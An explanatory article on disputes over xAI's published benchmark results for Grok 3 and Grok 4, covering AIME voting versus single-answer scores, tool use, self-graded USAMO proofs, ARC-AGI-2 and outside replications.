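# Disputes over xAI's reported benchmark results for Grok 3 and Grok 4

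## What xAI claimed, and how the four tests are scored

Grok 3 and Grok 4 are large language models that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company, released in February and July 2025. At each launch Musk called the new model the smartest AI in existence, and xAI supported the claim with scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Critics objected to how xAI had made some of the comparisons, and outside groups reran several of the tests. The dispute is about which scores are reliable. Both models are now out of date, but the question still matters to anyone who plots AI progress over time, because many of the data points come from the companies that made the models.

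### The two launches

Shein (2025), in *Grok 3 Launches Today*, reported Musk's description of Grok 3 as "the smartest AI on earth" on 17 February 2025, hours before the release. xAI used milder wording in its written announcement two days later, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), which called Grok 3 "our most advanced model yet" and claimed "leading performance across both academic benchmarks and real-world user preferences". xAI added that the models were still in training, so the launch scores came from versions it already expected to replace. The announcement also introduced Grok 3 (Think), a version that reasons for a few seconds to several minutes before answering.

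Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream on the evening of 9 July as "the smartest AI in the world", according to CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update*. xAI now made much the same claim, and its accompanying post, *Grok 4* (2025), called it "the most intelligent model in the world". Musk went further on academic questions, saying Grok 4 was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". In the same remark, according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025), he conceded that the model might at times lack common sense and had not yet discovered any new physics. xAI offered a second version, Grok 4 Heavy, to subscribers who paid $300 a month, compared with $30 for the ordinary model.

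xAI attributed both models' results largely to scale. It said that it had trained Grok 3 with ten times the computation of earlier leading models. For Grok 4 it concentrated on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and correct answers earn a reward, and it reported using more than ten times as much computation as before. It also widened the stock of problems with checkable answers from mathematics and programming to many other fields. That is worth knowing when reading the scores, because most of the tests below consist of problems with checkable answers.

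xAI could show only that its models had the highest score on particular tests under particular conditions, because no benchmark measures which model is "smartest". The argument has been about those conditions. xAI relied mainly on four tests.

### The four tests

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, written by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Contestants have three hours to answer fifteen questions, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two versions a year, for a total of thirty problems. The MAA does not run the exam for AI models, but anyone can give a model the problems and check its answers automatically, and AI companies generally do this themselves. The score is the share of problems solved, so each of the thirty is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a model with 28 correct answers scores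 93.3%. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, puts the historical median for human contestants at four to six out of fifteen. It has archived its version of the test because the top models score almost perfectly.

xAI also reported a result on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the contest to which the best AIME scorers go on. Here contestants write full proofs for six problems over two days, and human graders award each proof from 0 to 7 points. The maximum is 42, and Grok 4 Heavy's reported 61.9% is equivalent to 26 points. A program can mark the AIME, but a USAMO score depends on how strict the grader is with an incomplete proof.

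Humanity's Last Exam is broader. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised it, and nearly 1,000 subject experts wrote its 2,500 questions, which range from abstract algebra to the syllables of Biblical Hebrew. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. About 14% of all the questions include an image. According to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers first tried each proposed question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed. Some 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to human reviewers. The filter partly explains the low scores of early 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% and xAI's Grok 2 got 3.0%. The questions are public, so anyone can run the exam. In the organisers' own set-up, another language model, o3-mini, compares each answer with the official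 one. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to detect models that have memorised the public ones.

This test comes closest to Musk's remark about PhDs. Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do independent research. Grok 4's launch scores were far above those of the models the organisers had tested before release, but below 50% on the full exam, which is hard to reconcile with "every subject, no exceptions".

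ARC-AGI-2 requires almost no knowledge. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, writes the tasks. Its public set is open to everyone. Its semi-private set, which it uses to test companies' models, is unpublished, though the models receive the tasks during the test. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested the tasks on more than 400 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. Across all attempts at the final tasks, people got 66% of the test grids right.

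A score is the percentage of tasks solved. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise, and the best models they had tested by mid-May 2025 scored 3.0%. Two months later, Grok 4 scored 15.9%, clearly above that threshold but still far below what ordinary people managed. Top scores have risen quickly since then, and ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) reports 67.1% for that later xAI model on the semi-private set.

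LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, has no answer key. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built it as a public website where visitors type any request and see replies from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

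To turn votes into ratings, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking contestants from paired contests. It gives every model a strength, written ξ, and sets the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

The operators then choose the strengths that best fit all the votes. Only the differences between strengths matter, because adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A rating of 1402 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with other models' ratings. xAI quoted its result on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On that scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of contests, and a lead of 20 points to about 53%. The rating measures which replies visitors like, and they may like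 a reply that is incorrect. There is a separate dispute over how far companies can influence the ratings.

### One answer, sixty-four answers, tools and teams

The same model can get quite different scores on the same test, depending on how the tester runs it.

The simplest setting is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves when it gives one answer to each. Testers often repeat the whole test and average the results, so a score can equal a fractional number of problems. Grok 4's 91.7% on the AIME, for example, would be 27.5 problems out of 30.

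Under cons@64, short for "consensus at 64", the model answers each problem 64 times and the tester marks only its most common answer. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different, it earns 0.4 of a mark on average at pass@1 but almost certainly a full mark at cons@64. Voting can also lower the score if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the problem right. Both settings test the same trained model, but cons@64 uses about 64 times as much computation to answer each problem, known as test-time compute.

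"With tools" means that the model may run code, search the web or both during the test, and "without tools" means that it may do neither. xAI allowed both code and web search on Humanity's Last Exam. On the AIME, the tool was Python, a programming language. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the AIME setting with Python should not count at all, because the problems are meant to be solved by hand. One 2025 problem asks how many triples of whole numbers up to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187, which is hard to work out by hand but easy with a short program. xAI commissioned and paid for Epoch AI's evaluation, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

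Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of the model, or "agents", in parallel on the same question and compares their work before giving a single answer. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, Musk said the agents choose that answer by "comparing notes", not by majority vote. Heavy therefore resembles cons@64 in the computation it uses and pass@1 in its output. Heavy subscribers could get the behaviour that xAI had tested, whereas a Grok 3 user who asked a question once did not get a vote among 64 answers.

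### The launch figures

| Test | Model version | Setting | Score | Best rival shown | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Grok 3, early version codenamed "chocolate" | Visitors' votes | 1402 | Below 1400 | LMArena |
| AIME 2025 | Grok 3 (Think) | cons@64 | 93.3% | OpenAI o3-mini-high, lower | xAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4 | Without tools | 25.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.6% | xAI |
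| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4 | With tools | 38.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26.9% | xAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4 Heavy | With tools | 44.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26.9% | xAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only questions | Grok 4 Heavy | With tools | 50.7% | None | xAI |
| AIME 2025 | Grok 4 | Without tools | 91.7% | OpenAI o3 with Python, 98.4% | xAI |
| AIME 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | With Python | 100% | OpenAI o3 with Python, 98.4% | xAI |
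| USAMO 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | Written proofs | 61.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, 49.4% | xAI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grok 4 | Semi-private set | 15.9% | Claude Opus 4, 8.6% | ARC Prize |

News reports disagree on some of the Grok 4 figures, probably in part because of how xAI released them. The company presented the results in a livestream video, and the day after the launch Willison wrote in a weblog entry, *Grok 4*, that he had not found xAI's own written version. He linked to a TechCrunch report of the scores instead, and could not tell whether they belonged to Grok 4 or to Heavy. xAI's written post settles most of the conflicts. It gives 15.9% for ARC-AGI-2, not the 16.2% in some reports. The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model* printed the higher figure directly above an ARC Prize announcement with the lower one. Heavy scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam with Python and web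 search, so *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* wrongly lists this as a result without tools. Reports also vary on what the ordinary Grok 4 scored on the AIME with Python, but that number matters little if Epoch AI is right about the setting.

The 50.7% needs more care than the rest because it applies to the text-only subset of Humanity's Last Exam. xAI wrote at one point in its post, without qualification, that Heavy was the first model to score 50% on the exam, and mentioned the subset only further down. On the full exam Heavy scored below 45%. The gap suggests Heavy may be weak on image questions. Text-only questions make up about 86% of the exam, so if both scores came from the same run, Heavy got only about one in twenty of the image questions right.

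When xAI announced the ten results, outsiders had measured only two of them, the Arena rating and the ARC-AGI-2 score. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that ARC Prize confirmed the ARC-AGI-2 score on tasks xAI had not seen. Other groups have since checked more of the Grok 4 figures. The first public dispute was over Grok 3's AIME result, because xAI's chart compared a Grok 3 score based on a vote among 64 answers with a rival's score based on single answers.

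## The Grok 3 mathematics chart: 64 attempts against one

xAI's chart for the 2025 AIME put Grok 3 (Think) at 93.3% and a smaller version, Grok 3 mini, at 90.8%. It put o3-mini-high, which is OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini on its highest effort setting, at about 86.6%. Both Grok figures came from a vote among 64 answers (cons@64), and OpenAI's came from single answers (pass@1). With single answers, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, Grok 3 (Think) scored 77.3% and Grok 3 mini 82%, so o3-mini-high was ahead of both.

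### What the chart showed

xAI did not hide the lower scores. The Grok bars had a paler section at the top for what the vote added, but people who watched the livestream on 17 February could not be sure what it meant. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces a post on X from the next day, whose writer reasoned that if "the light blue part" came from multiple attempts, Grok 3 was really about as good as o1, a model OpenAI had announced the previous September. In Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also asked what the shaded regions showed. xAI named the setting on 19 February, when its written post attributed the 93.3% to "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The text of the post did not mention the 77.3%.

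The o3-mini-high figure came from MathArena, a site where researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT test models on new mathematics contests. According to *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), each model answers every problem four times, and its score is the average, with no voting. So xAI could not have taken a cons@64 score for o3-mini-high from that site. It could have produced one for about $120, since Balunovic and colleagues paid about $1.92 to run o3-mini-high through a contest once, and cons@64 takes 64 runs.

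The same problem affected a science score, though fewer people noticed. xAI's post gave Grok 3 (Think) 84.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, without saying how many attempts the score reflected. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, rounded this to 85% and compared it with 80% for o3-mini. Google DeepMind later listed 84.6% as Grok 3's score with multiple attempts and 80.2% as its score with one. If the o3-mini figure came from single attempts, as it did on the AIME, comparing single attempts would reduce Grok 3's lead from nearly five points to almost nothing.

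An X user quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Go Grok Yourself* also complained that the livestream chart omitted o3, a larger OpenAI model whose announced scores were clearly higher than Grok 3's. xAI had a reasonable case for leaving o3 out of a comparison of available models, since OpenAI had not yet released it, but a weaker one if the chart was meant to support the claim of "the smartest AI on earth".

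### How a vote raises a score

To see what voting does, suppose a model takes a test of ten problems. It has a 95% chance of getting each of the first six right, a 50% chance on each of the next two and a 30% chance on the ninth. No single wrong answer comes up often on any of these nine. On the tenth problem, it gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| Problems | Chance that one answer is right | Marks at pass@1 | Marks at cons@64 | Marks if any of 64 answers may count |
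|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 95% | 5.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Two | 50% | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
| One | 30% | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 10%, with one wrong answer at 60% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 7.1 | 9 | 10 |

The same model scores 71% at pass@1 and about 90% at cons@64. Most of the gain comes from the three problems it gets right 50% or 30% of the time. On the 30% problem, about 19 of the 64 answers are right and each wrong answer appears once or twice, so the right answer easily wins the vote.

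On the tenth problem, the right answer gets about six votes and the most common wrong answer gets about 38, so more attempts would only make the wrong result more certain. With enough attempts, the cons@64 score approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one. Grok 3 (Think) missed two of the thirty problems under this setting, presumably because a wrong answer got more votes than the right one.

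The last column of the table uses a more generous measure, counting a problem as solved if any of the 64 attempts succeeds. The invented model almost always gets the tenth problem right at least once in 64 tries, so it scores nearly 100%. But someone has to know the right answer already to pick out the successful attempt. Taking a vote doesn't require that, so a user with enough money and patience could reproduce a cons@64 result on a new problem. This is the best defence of publishing cons@64 scores, and it is reasonable as long as the rival model's score is also calculated by voting.

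Voting does not always help. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, reports that a vote among 64 answers raised o1's score on the 2024 AIME from 74.4% to 83.3% but slightly lowered its score on GPQA's biology questions, from 69.2% to 68.4%.

### The exchange between OpenAI and xAI

Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, accused the Grok team on 20 February of having incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals". He called Grok 3 a decent model but wrote that o3-mini was better "in every eval". TechCrunch reported, and LatestLY repeated, a narrower objection from another OpenAI employee that xAI's chart had no cons@64 score for o3-mini-high. That objection was correct. Power's claim about every evaluation was too broad, at least if it covered the whole Grok 3 family. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high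 on the 2024 AIME, on GPQA and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied the same day: "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". He was right about how the bars were drawn. OpenAI's o1 post used solid bars for pass@1 and shading for a vote among 64 answers, and OpenAI (2025) used grey shading for the same purpose when it launched o3-mini on 31 January. Two months before the Grok 3 launch, Lambert remarked in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* that people commonly missed what the shading in OpenAI's charts meant.

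OpenAI's comparisons differed from xAI's, though. The o1 post gave both settings for all three models on its AIME chart, so readers could compare the models under the same setting. The o3-mini post, as Data Phoenix reads it, was meant to show that o3-mini-high with single answers beat o1 even when o1's answers were chosen by vote. That comparison is also uneven, but it disadvantages the model OpenAI was promoting, whereas xAI's favored its own. Tech Edition (2025) makes the more common point against Babuschkin, that OpenAI had mainly compared its own models with one another. That point seems less important, because a company can also mislead customers about whether its new model is better than its old one.

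A pseudonymous commentator on X, Teortaxes, redrew the chart with cons@64 scores for nearly every model. Some readers took it as an attack on OpenAI and others as an attack on Grok. Teortaxes thought that Grok looked good on it, and that o3-mini-high's single-answer score deserved more scrutiny because the "high" setting also raises accuracy by using more computation. Results from Balunovic and colleagues support the second point. With single answers, o3-mini scored 48.3% on the 2025 AIME at low effort, 76.7% at medium and 86.7% at high. Going from low to high effort added 38 points, more than twice the 16 points that voting added to Grok 3 (Think).

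Lambert had raised the same difficulty the day after the launch, writing that nobody outside the companies knew how much computing each score took. Balunovic and colleagues later paid an average of about $0.34 for a run of Grok 3 mini at high effort and $1.92 for a run of o3-mini-high. The two averages cover different sets of contests, so they are rough, and price is only a proxy for computation. Still, 64 runs of Grok 3 mini would have cost about $22, or eleven times as much as one run of o3-mini-high. For the price of one o3-mini-high run, a user could have taken a vote among five Grok 3 mini answers to each problem. xAI's chart did not include an equal-cost comparison of roughly this kind.

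### How much a lead of two problems is worth

Even with matching settings, the test's small size would have limited the comparison. The 6.7-point lead on xAI's chart amounted to two questions, and Grok 3 (Think)'s deficit with single answers to slightly less than three.

Suppose that the thirty problems are a random sample from all the problems the exam's writers might have set. For a model that would solve 80% of that larger pool, the standard error, which is the typical size of the gap between the measured score and the true one, is

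√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073,

or about 7 points. About a third of the time the score would be off by more than that. Averaging several runs reduces the luck in individual answers, but the luck in which problems came up remains.

Balunovic and colleagues report a narrower margin for o3-mini-high, 86.7% plus or minus 6.1 points at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a standard error of about 3 points. They treat the 120 answers, four to each problem, as 120 separate trials. The resulting margin is a fair measure of how much the score would vary if the model took the same exam again, but it is too narrow for predicting how the model would do on other problems, because repeated answers to one problem give little information about performance on another.

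The standard error is larger still for the gap between two models that sat different exams. If one scored about 87% and the other about 77%, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, as large as the difference itself. Testing both models on the same problems helps, because an unusually hard exam lowers both scores and the effect largely cancels. If one model solves 26 of the thirty problems and the other solves 23, all among those 26, the standard error of the difference falls to 5.5 points.

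Balunovic and colleagues use this pairing in their rankings. Their test repeatedly swaps the two models' results on randomly chosen problems and checks how often the swaps produce a gap as large as the real one. In the invented case, only three problems separate the models, and the same model does better on all three. Random swapping would give that outcome one time in eight, which is too often to rule out luck. On the real AIME results, the test could only narrow o3-mini-high's rank to between 4th and 24th among 51 models.

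In the same tests, Grok 3 mini at high effort scored 81.7% on the AIME, five points behind o3-mini-high, but led it by 74.2% to 67.5% on the February 2025 HMMT, a harder tournament for high-school students. Averaged over the two contests, the models are less than one point apart. These single-answer scores from an outside group suggest that the two models were about equally good at competition mathematics. The 81.7% is close to the 82% that xAI had published for Grok 3 mini, although the version tested may not have been the one from the launch. Balunovic and colleagues list no result for the full Grok 3 (Think), so its 77.3% lacks a similar check.

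### Were the problems already online?

Some critics doubted the AIME itself, saying that problems much like those on the 2025 exam were already on the web. Balunovic and colleagues searched with OpenAI's Deep Research tool and found similar problems online for 8 of the 30. The first problem, for example, resembles a Quora question about number bases. Six of the eight come from the first half of their exam papers, where the AIME puts its easier problems. Balunovic and colleagues concluded that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

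They found stronger signs of contamination in the 2024 exam. To allow for differences in difficulty, they compared the models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams with those of human contestants at the same percentile. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, which suggests that the problems or their solutions had been in the training data. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025) had earlier reported similar scores on the two exams and taken that as some reassurance about contamination. The later comparison is better evidence because it adjusts for difficulty, and it makes the 2025 exam the better one for judging Grok 3.

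Both companies had access to old web pages, so those pages poorly explain a gap between the two models. The release dates are more relevant. OpenAI released o3-mini before the 2025 exam, so that version could not have learned from the actual problems. xAI launched Grok 3 five days after the date it gave for the exam, 12 February, and was still training it. MathArena marks models released after a contest because they could have trained on its problems. But Balunovic and colleagues think a few days is too short for a company to add new problems to its training, and none of the critics produced evidence that xAI had done so.

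None of them showed that xAI's scores were false, either. Google DeepMind, a competitor, later published both of Grok 3's AIME scores in its own table, listing 77.3% under single attempts and 93.3% under multiple attempts. However, the scores did not support the ranking. Grok 3 (Think) was ahead of o3-mini-high only when it had 64 answers to o3-mini-high's one. With one answer each, it was behind, but by too little for a thirty-problem exam to establish which model was better.

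## Grok 4's scores when outsiders ran the tests

Outside groups ran several of the benchmarks on Grok 4. When they gave the ordinary model the same test under similar conditions, they got roughly the scores xAI had published. They could test Grok 4 Heavy, which had the most striking scores, much less because xAI did not offer it through an API, the interface that lets a program send a model thousands of questions.

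### ARC-AGI-2

Grok 4's ARC-AGI-2 score is the best confirmed. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, told Scientific American that xAI had contacted the foundation with its own results. The foundation then tested the model on tasks that xAI did not have, confirmed the results and approved the slide that xAI showed at the launch.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the semi-private set behind that score has 120 tasks. The foundation also keeps a private set of another 120, which decides its annual competition, and publishes 400 training tasks, which demonstrate the format. Keeping the test tasks hidden prevents companies from training a model on the solutions, which it could then repeat without working out any rules. The semi-private set is less secure than the private one because companies' servers receive its tasks during a test. That was probably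 a smaller worry in July 2025 than later, since ARC-AGI-2 was then only a few months old.

Grok 4's score of 15.9% is about 19 of the 120 tasks, and Claude Opus 4's 8.6% is about 10. These counts are approximate because about a third of the tasks have more than one test grid, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

Grok 4 was probably better at these tasks than Claude Opus 4, but the totals alone don't prove it, because how easily luck could produce a nine-task gap depends on which tasks each model solved. If Grok 4 solved all ten of Claude's tasks and nine more, two equally good models would split those nine tasks nine to nothing, in either direction, only about once in 256 times. If the models had only five solved tasks in common, Grok 4 would lead by fourteen to five on the tasks where they differed, and equally good models would show a gap at least that large about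 once in 16 times.

Some critics accepted the score but suspected that xAI had trained Grok 4 with this test in mind, because the result looked too good beside the model's performance elsewhere. A hidden set cannot settle whether it did, because a company can train a model on the public tasks, and on any number of new ones in the same style, without seeing a hidden task. Such training does raise scores. Chollet and colleagues report that the team that won the foundation's 2025 competition, with 24% on the private set, relied heavily on artificially generated training data.

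The foundation came to a similar view of leading models in general. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) wrote that models could now overfit even a well-designed hidden test if its tasks were too much like the public ones. It believed this was happening with ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". Its evidence was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, although the foundation gives models the grids as plain numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. This suggests that Gemini's training data included a lot of ARC material. The foundation did not know how much this helped.

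That evidence makes the suspicion about Grok 4 more plausible but doesn't confirm it. The rules allow practising on public tasks, so the 15.9% score is valid either way. However, xAI presented the score as part of "a leap in frontier intelligence", and such practice would weaken that inference.

Grok 4 kept its lead on ARC-AGI after OpenAI released GPT-5. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% at $0.73 per task, while Grok 4 cost between $2 and $4. Independent developers also built systems on top of Grok 4 that generated candidate solutions and refined them, and one of these reached 29.4%, according to TechRound's *Will Elon Musk's Next Grok Model Reach AGI*. When the foundation asked the developers why they had chosen Grok 4, they said it had done best in testing. The developers only wanted a high score, so their choice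 is decent evidence that Grok 4 was unusually good at ARC tasks, whatever the reason.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 15.9% | $2 to $4 | xAI, The Decoder |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (High) | 9.9% | $0.73 | The Decoder |
| Later in 2025 | Open-source system built on Grok 4 | 29.4% | $30.40 | TechRound |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | ARC Prize |
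| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | System built on Gemini 3 Pro by the company Poetiq | 54% | About $30 | ARC Prize |

Within five months, Gemini 3 Pro had about twice Grok 4's score at less than half the cost. A year after that, top scores left little room for improvement on the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in the 2026 competition, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Competition entries run offline, so they cannot use a company's largest models. One 2026 entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model and four modest graphics processors.

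The foundation has also made its testing more formal since Grok 4's launch. Under a programme called ARC Prize Verified, it recognises only scores that it has measured itself on hidden tasks, gives those scores a badge, and has a panel of outside academics review its methods. It announced the programme alongside donations from five AI companies and said that the donations would not affect testing.

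ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now requires companies to agree not to retain the tasks. Models get no code or web search by default, partly because a search could leak a task onto the web. Staff and board members with a stake in a company take no part in decisions about its models, and the foundation publishes results within 30 days of a model's release. It can withdraw results and ban anyone who manipulates a test. It also compares scores on public and hidden tasks, and expects them to be within three points of each other for outside developers' submissions on ARC-AGI-2. However, it runs each test only once, for a maximum of $10,000, so any single score still depends partly on luck.

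### Mathematics contests

Epoch AI compared xAI's figures for the AIME and the February 2025 HMMT with those from MathArena, a site run by ETH Zurich and INSAIT, and found no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that xAI did not greatly inflate the scores, but it leaves room for small errors, because even a difference of two problems out of thirty would usually not be statistically significant.

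MathArena also tested rival models under the same conditions. Epoch AI combined those results with its own on a practice version of the AIME, for a total of 105 problems. Grok 4 scored 88%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini tied for second with 85%. The three-point gap is about three problems, no more than the standard error of either score. Epoch AI called the result a small step forward.

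Epoch AI also looked at how Grok 4 got its answers and described it as good at "grinding out" long calculations. One HMMT problem asks for the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The official solution first solves the same question for triangles and rectangles, then extends the result to the hexagon. Grok 4, the first model to solve the problem in MathArena's tests, placed the hexagon on a coordinate grid and worked through a quadruple integral. This method is valid, but a human contestant would probably run out of time using it.

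A model with Python can hand much of this calculation to a program, which is why Epoch AI objected to testing with Python. In MathArena's tests, no model had solved the AIME problem about triples of whole numbers. Epoch AI gave it to Grok 4 100 times without tools, and the model got it right twice. The problem is one of the thirty on the 2025 AIME, so Heavy's 100% with Python must include a correct answer to it. That answer may reflect only the ability to write a short script. OpenAI's o3 also had Python for its 98.4%, so xAI's comparison was fair to o3, but by then the test was too easy to separate the two models.

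### Mathematical proofs

Grok 4 Heavy's 61.9% on the USAMO is much harder to check, because xAI graded the proofs itself. MathArena's graders use a set rubric and do not know which model wrote a proof. Epoch AI pointed out that no company met that standard at the time, but that they could at least publish a grading guide in advance and the graded proofs afterwards.

xAI did tell Epoch AI how the score broke down. Heavy reliably solved three of the six problems, and on the two hardest it sometimes earned 5 or 6 points out of 7. Three full solutions are worth 21 of the 42 points, or 50%. The remaining five points or so that make up 61.9% must have come mainly from partial credit on the two hardest problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, the closest rival on xAI's chart, had 49.4%, which Google had also graded internally. So nearly all of Heavy's lead depended on how generously xAI marked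 two incomplete proofs.

Epoch AI read xAI's top-rated attempts at both problems. One problem is about a game in which a player marks infinitely many cities on a plane, and Heavy's proof included a step that works only for a finite number. The other asks for a proof that whole cupcakes can always be distributed among a group of people so that each person is satisfied. Heavy proved this only for fractions of cupcakes. Epoch AI's writer did not know whether the argument could be repaired, and was inclined to grade it more harshly than xAI had. USAMO graders usually give 5 or 6 points only to a nearly complete solution with small flaws, and 1 or 2 points for useful steps that are still far from a solution. By that standard, the cupcake proof looks like it deserves a low score, and the city proof's score is debatable.

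MathArena then tested Grok 4 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of similar difficulty. It was held about a week after the launch, so the problems were too new to be in the model's training data. For each answer, MathArena had the model attempt 32 proofs and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament, and human graders marked the winner. MathArena used this method to get each model's best performance, and it resembles Heavy's method of comparing several attempts. Grok 4 scored 12%. Most of its attempts gave a final answer with no argument, which earns very little credit in a proof contest.

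xAI suggested a short prompt that it had used in training, and with this prompt Grok 4 wrote longer proofs and scored 21%. The second score is not strictly comparable with other models' scores, since they had no prompt from their makers. Even so, Grok 4 never got more than 3 points out of 7 on any attempt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fully solved one problem in two of its four attempts.

The 61.9% on one olympiad and the 12% or 21% on another came from different model versions, problems and graders, so the gap does not show that xAI's grading was wrong. It is not possible to tell from these numbers how much each difference contributed. The method of testing can also matter a lot. Google and OpenAI announced scores equivalent to 83% on the same IMO from unreleased systems, and Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, reported matching that with the public Gemini 2.5 Pro and a more elaborate set-up. Epoch AI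 found his result plausible, partly because five of the six problems that year were unusually easy.

### FrontierMath and the mathematicians

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of math problems, which range from advanced undergraduate level to early-career research. Because the problems are unpublished and xAI had reported no score on them at the launch, they were a useful check on whether Grok 4's ability extended beyond well-known contests. Epoch AI ran Grok 4 twice on the three easier tiers, and it scored 14% and 12%, higher than every other model Epoch AI had run except o4-mini. Across the two runs, Grok 4 solved six problems that none of those models had solved. On the hardest tier, it solved one of 48 problems, and other models had already solved that one.

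Epoch AI's software stopped a model after 100,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Several models were reaching that limit and might have scored higher with a higher limit. OpenAI, which made o4-mini, also had access to FrontierMath problems that other companies did not have, though Epoch AI did not suggest that this explained o4-mini's lead. Grok 4's second place on private problems is consistent with it being about level with its best rivals, and is much better than one would expect if xAI had prepared it only for familiar contests.

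Epoch AI also hired two professional mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, to use the ordinary Grok 4. Both thought it was very good at finding relevant papers, including obscure ones. They rated its proofs about as good as those of other leading models, but not good enough for research. Naskręcki said that its arguments were often "full of gaps", and that some convincing-looking proofs were wrong. Their view is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that Grok 4 is "better than PhD level in every subject", at least in mathematics.

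### Humanity's Last Exam

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks on many models, measured about 24% for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a record at the time. That is close to the 25.4% xAI reported for the ordinary model without tools. Some people compare it with the 44.4% xAI advertised, which makes the gap look much larger, but that score is for Grok 4 Heavy with tools.

Grok 4's higher scores depend on additions to the model. It led Gemini 2.5 Pro by about four points without tools, almost twelve with tools, and more than seventeen with Heavy, which runs copies of the model in parallel. The best-known comparison, Heavy's 44.4% against Gemini's 26.9%, is therefore between several copies of one model and what was apparently a single copy of the other.

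The middle comparison, 38.6% against 26.9% for Gemini and 24.9% for o3, is fairer, because Scientific American lists all three as scores with tools. Scores with tools can still differ because one company's search engine finds more than another's, or because a tester allows more searches or more time. xAI had also trained Grok 4 to choose its own searches and run code. That training helps users who want hard questions answered, but it may explain much of the gap, so the gap does not show that Grok 4 knew more or reasoned better than Gemini.

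A test's set-up can greatly change a model's score. ARC Prize's more recent *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a newer test when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize publishes such scores separately and labels each set-up.

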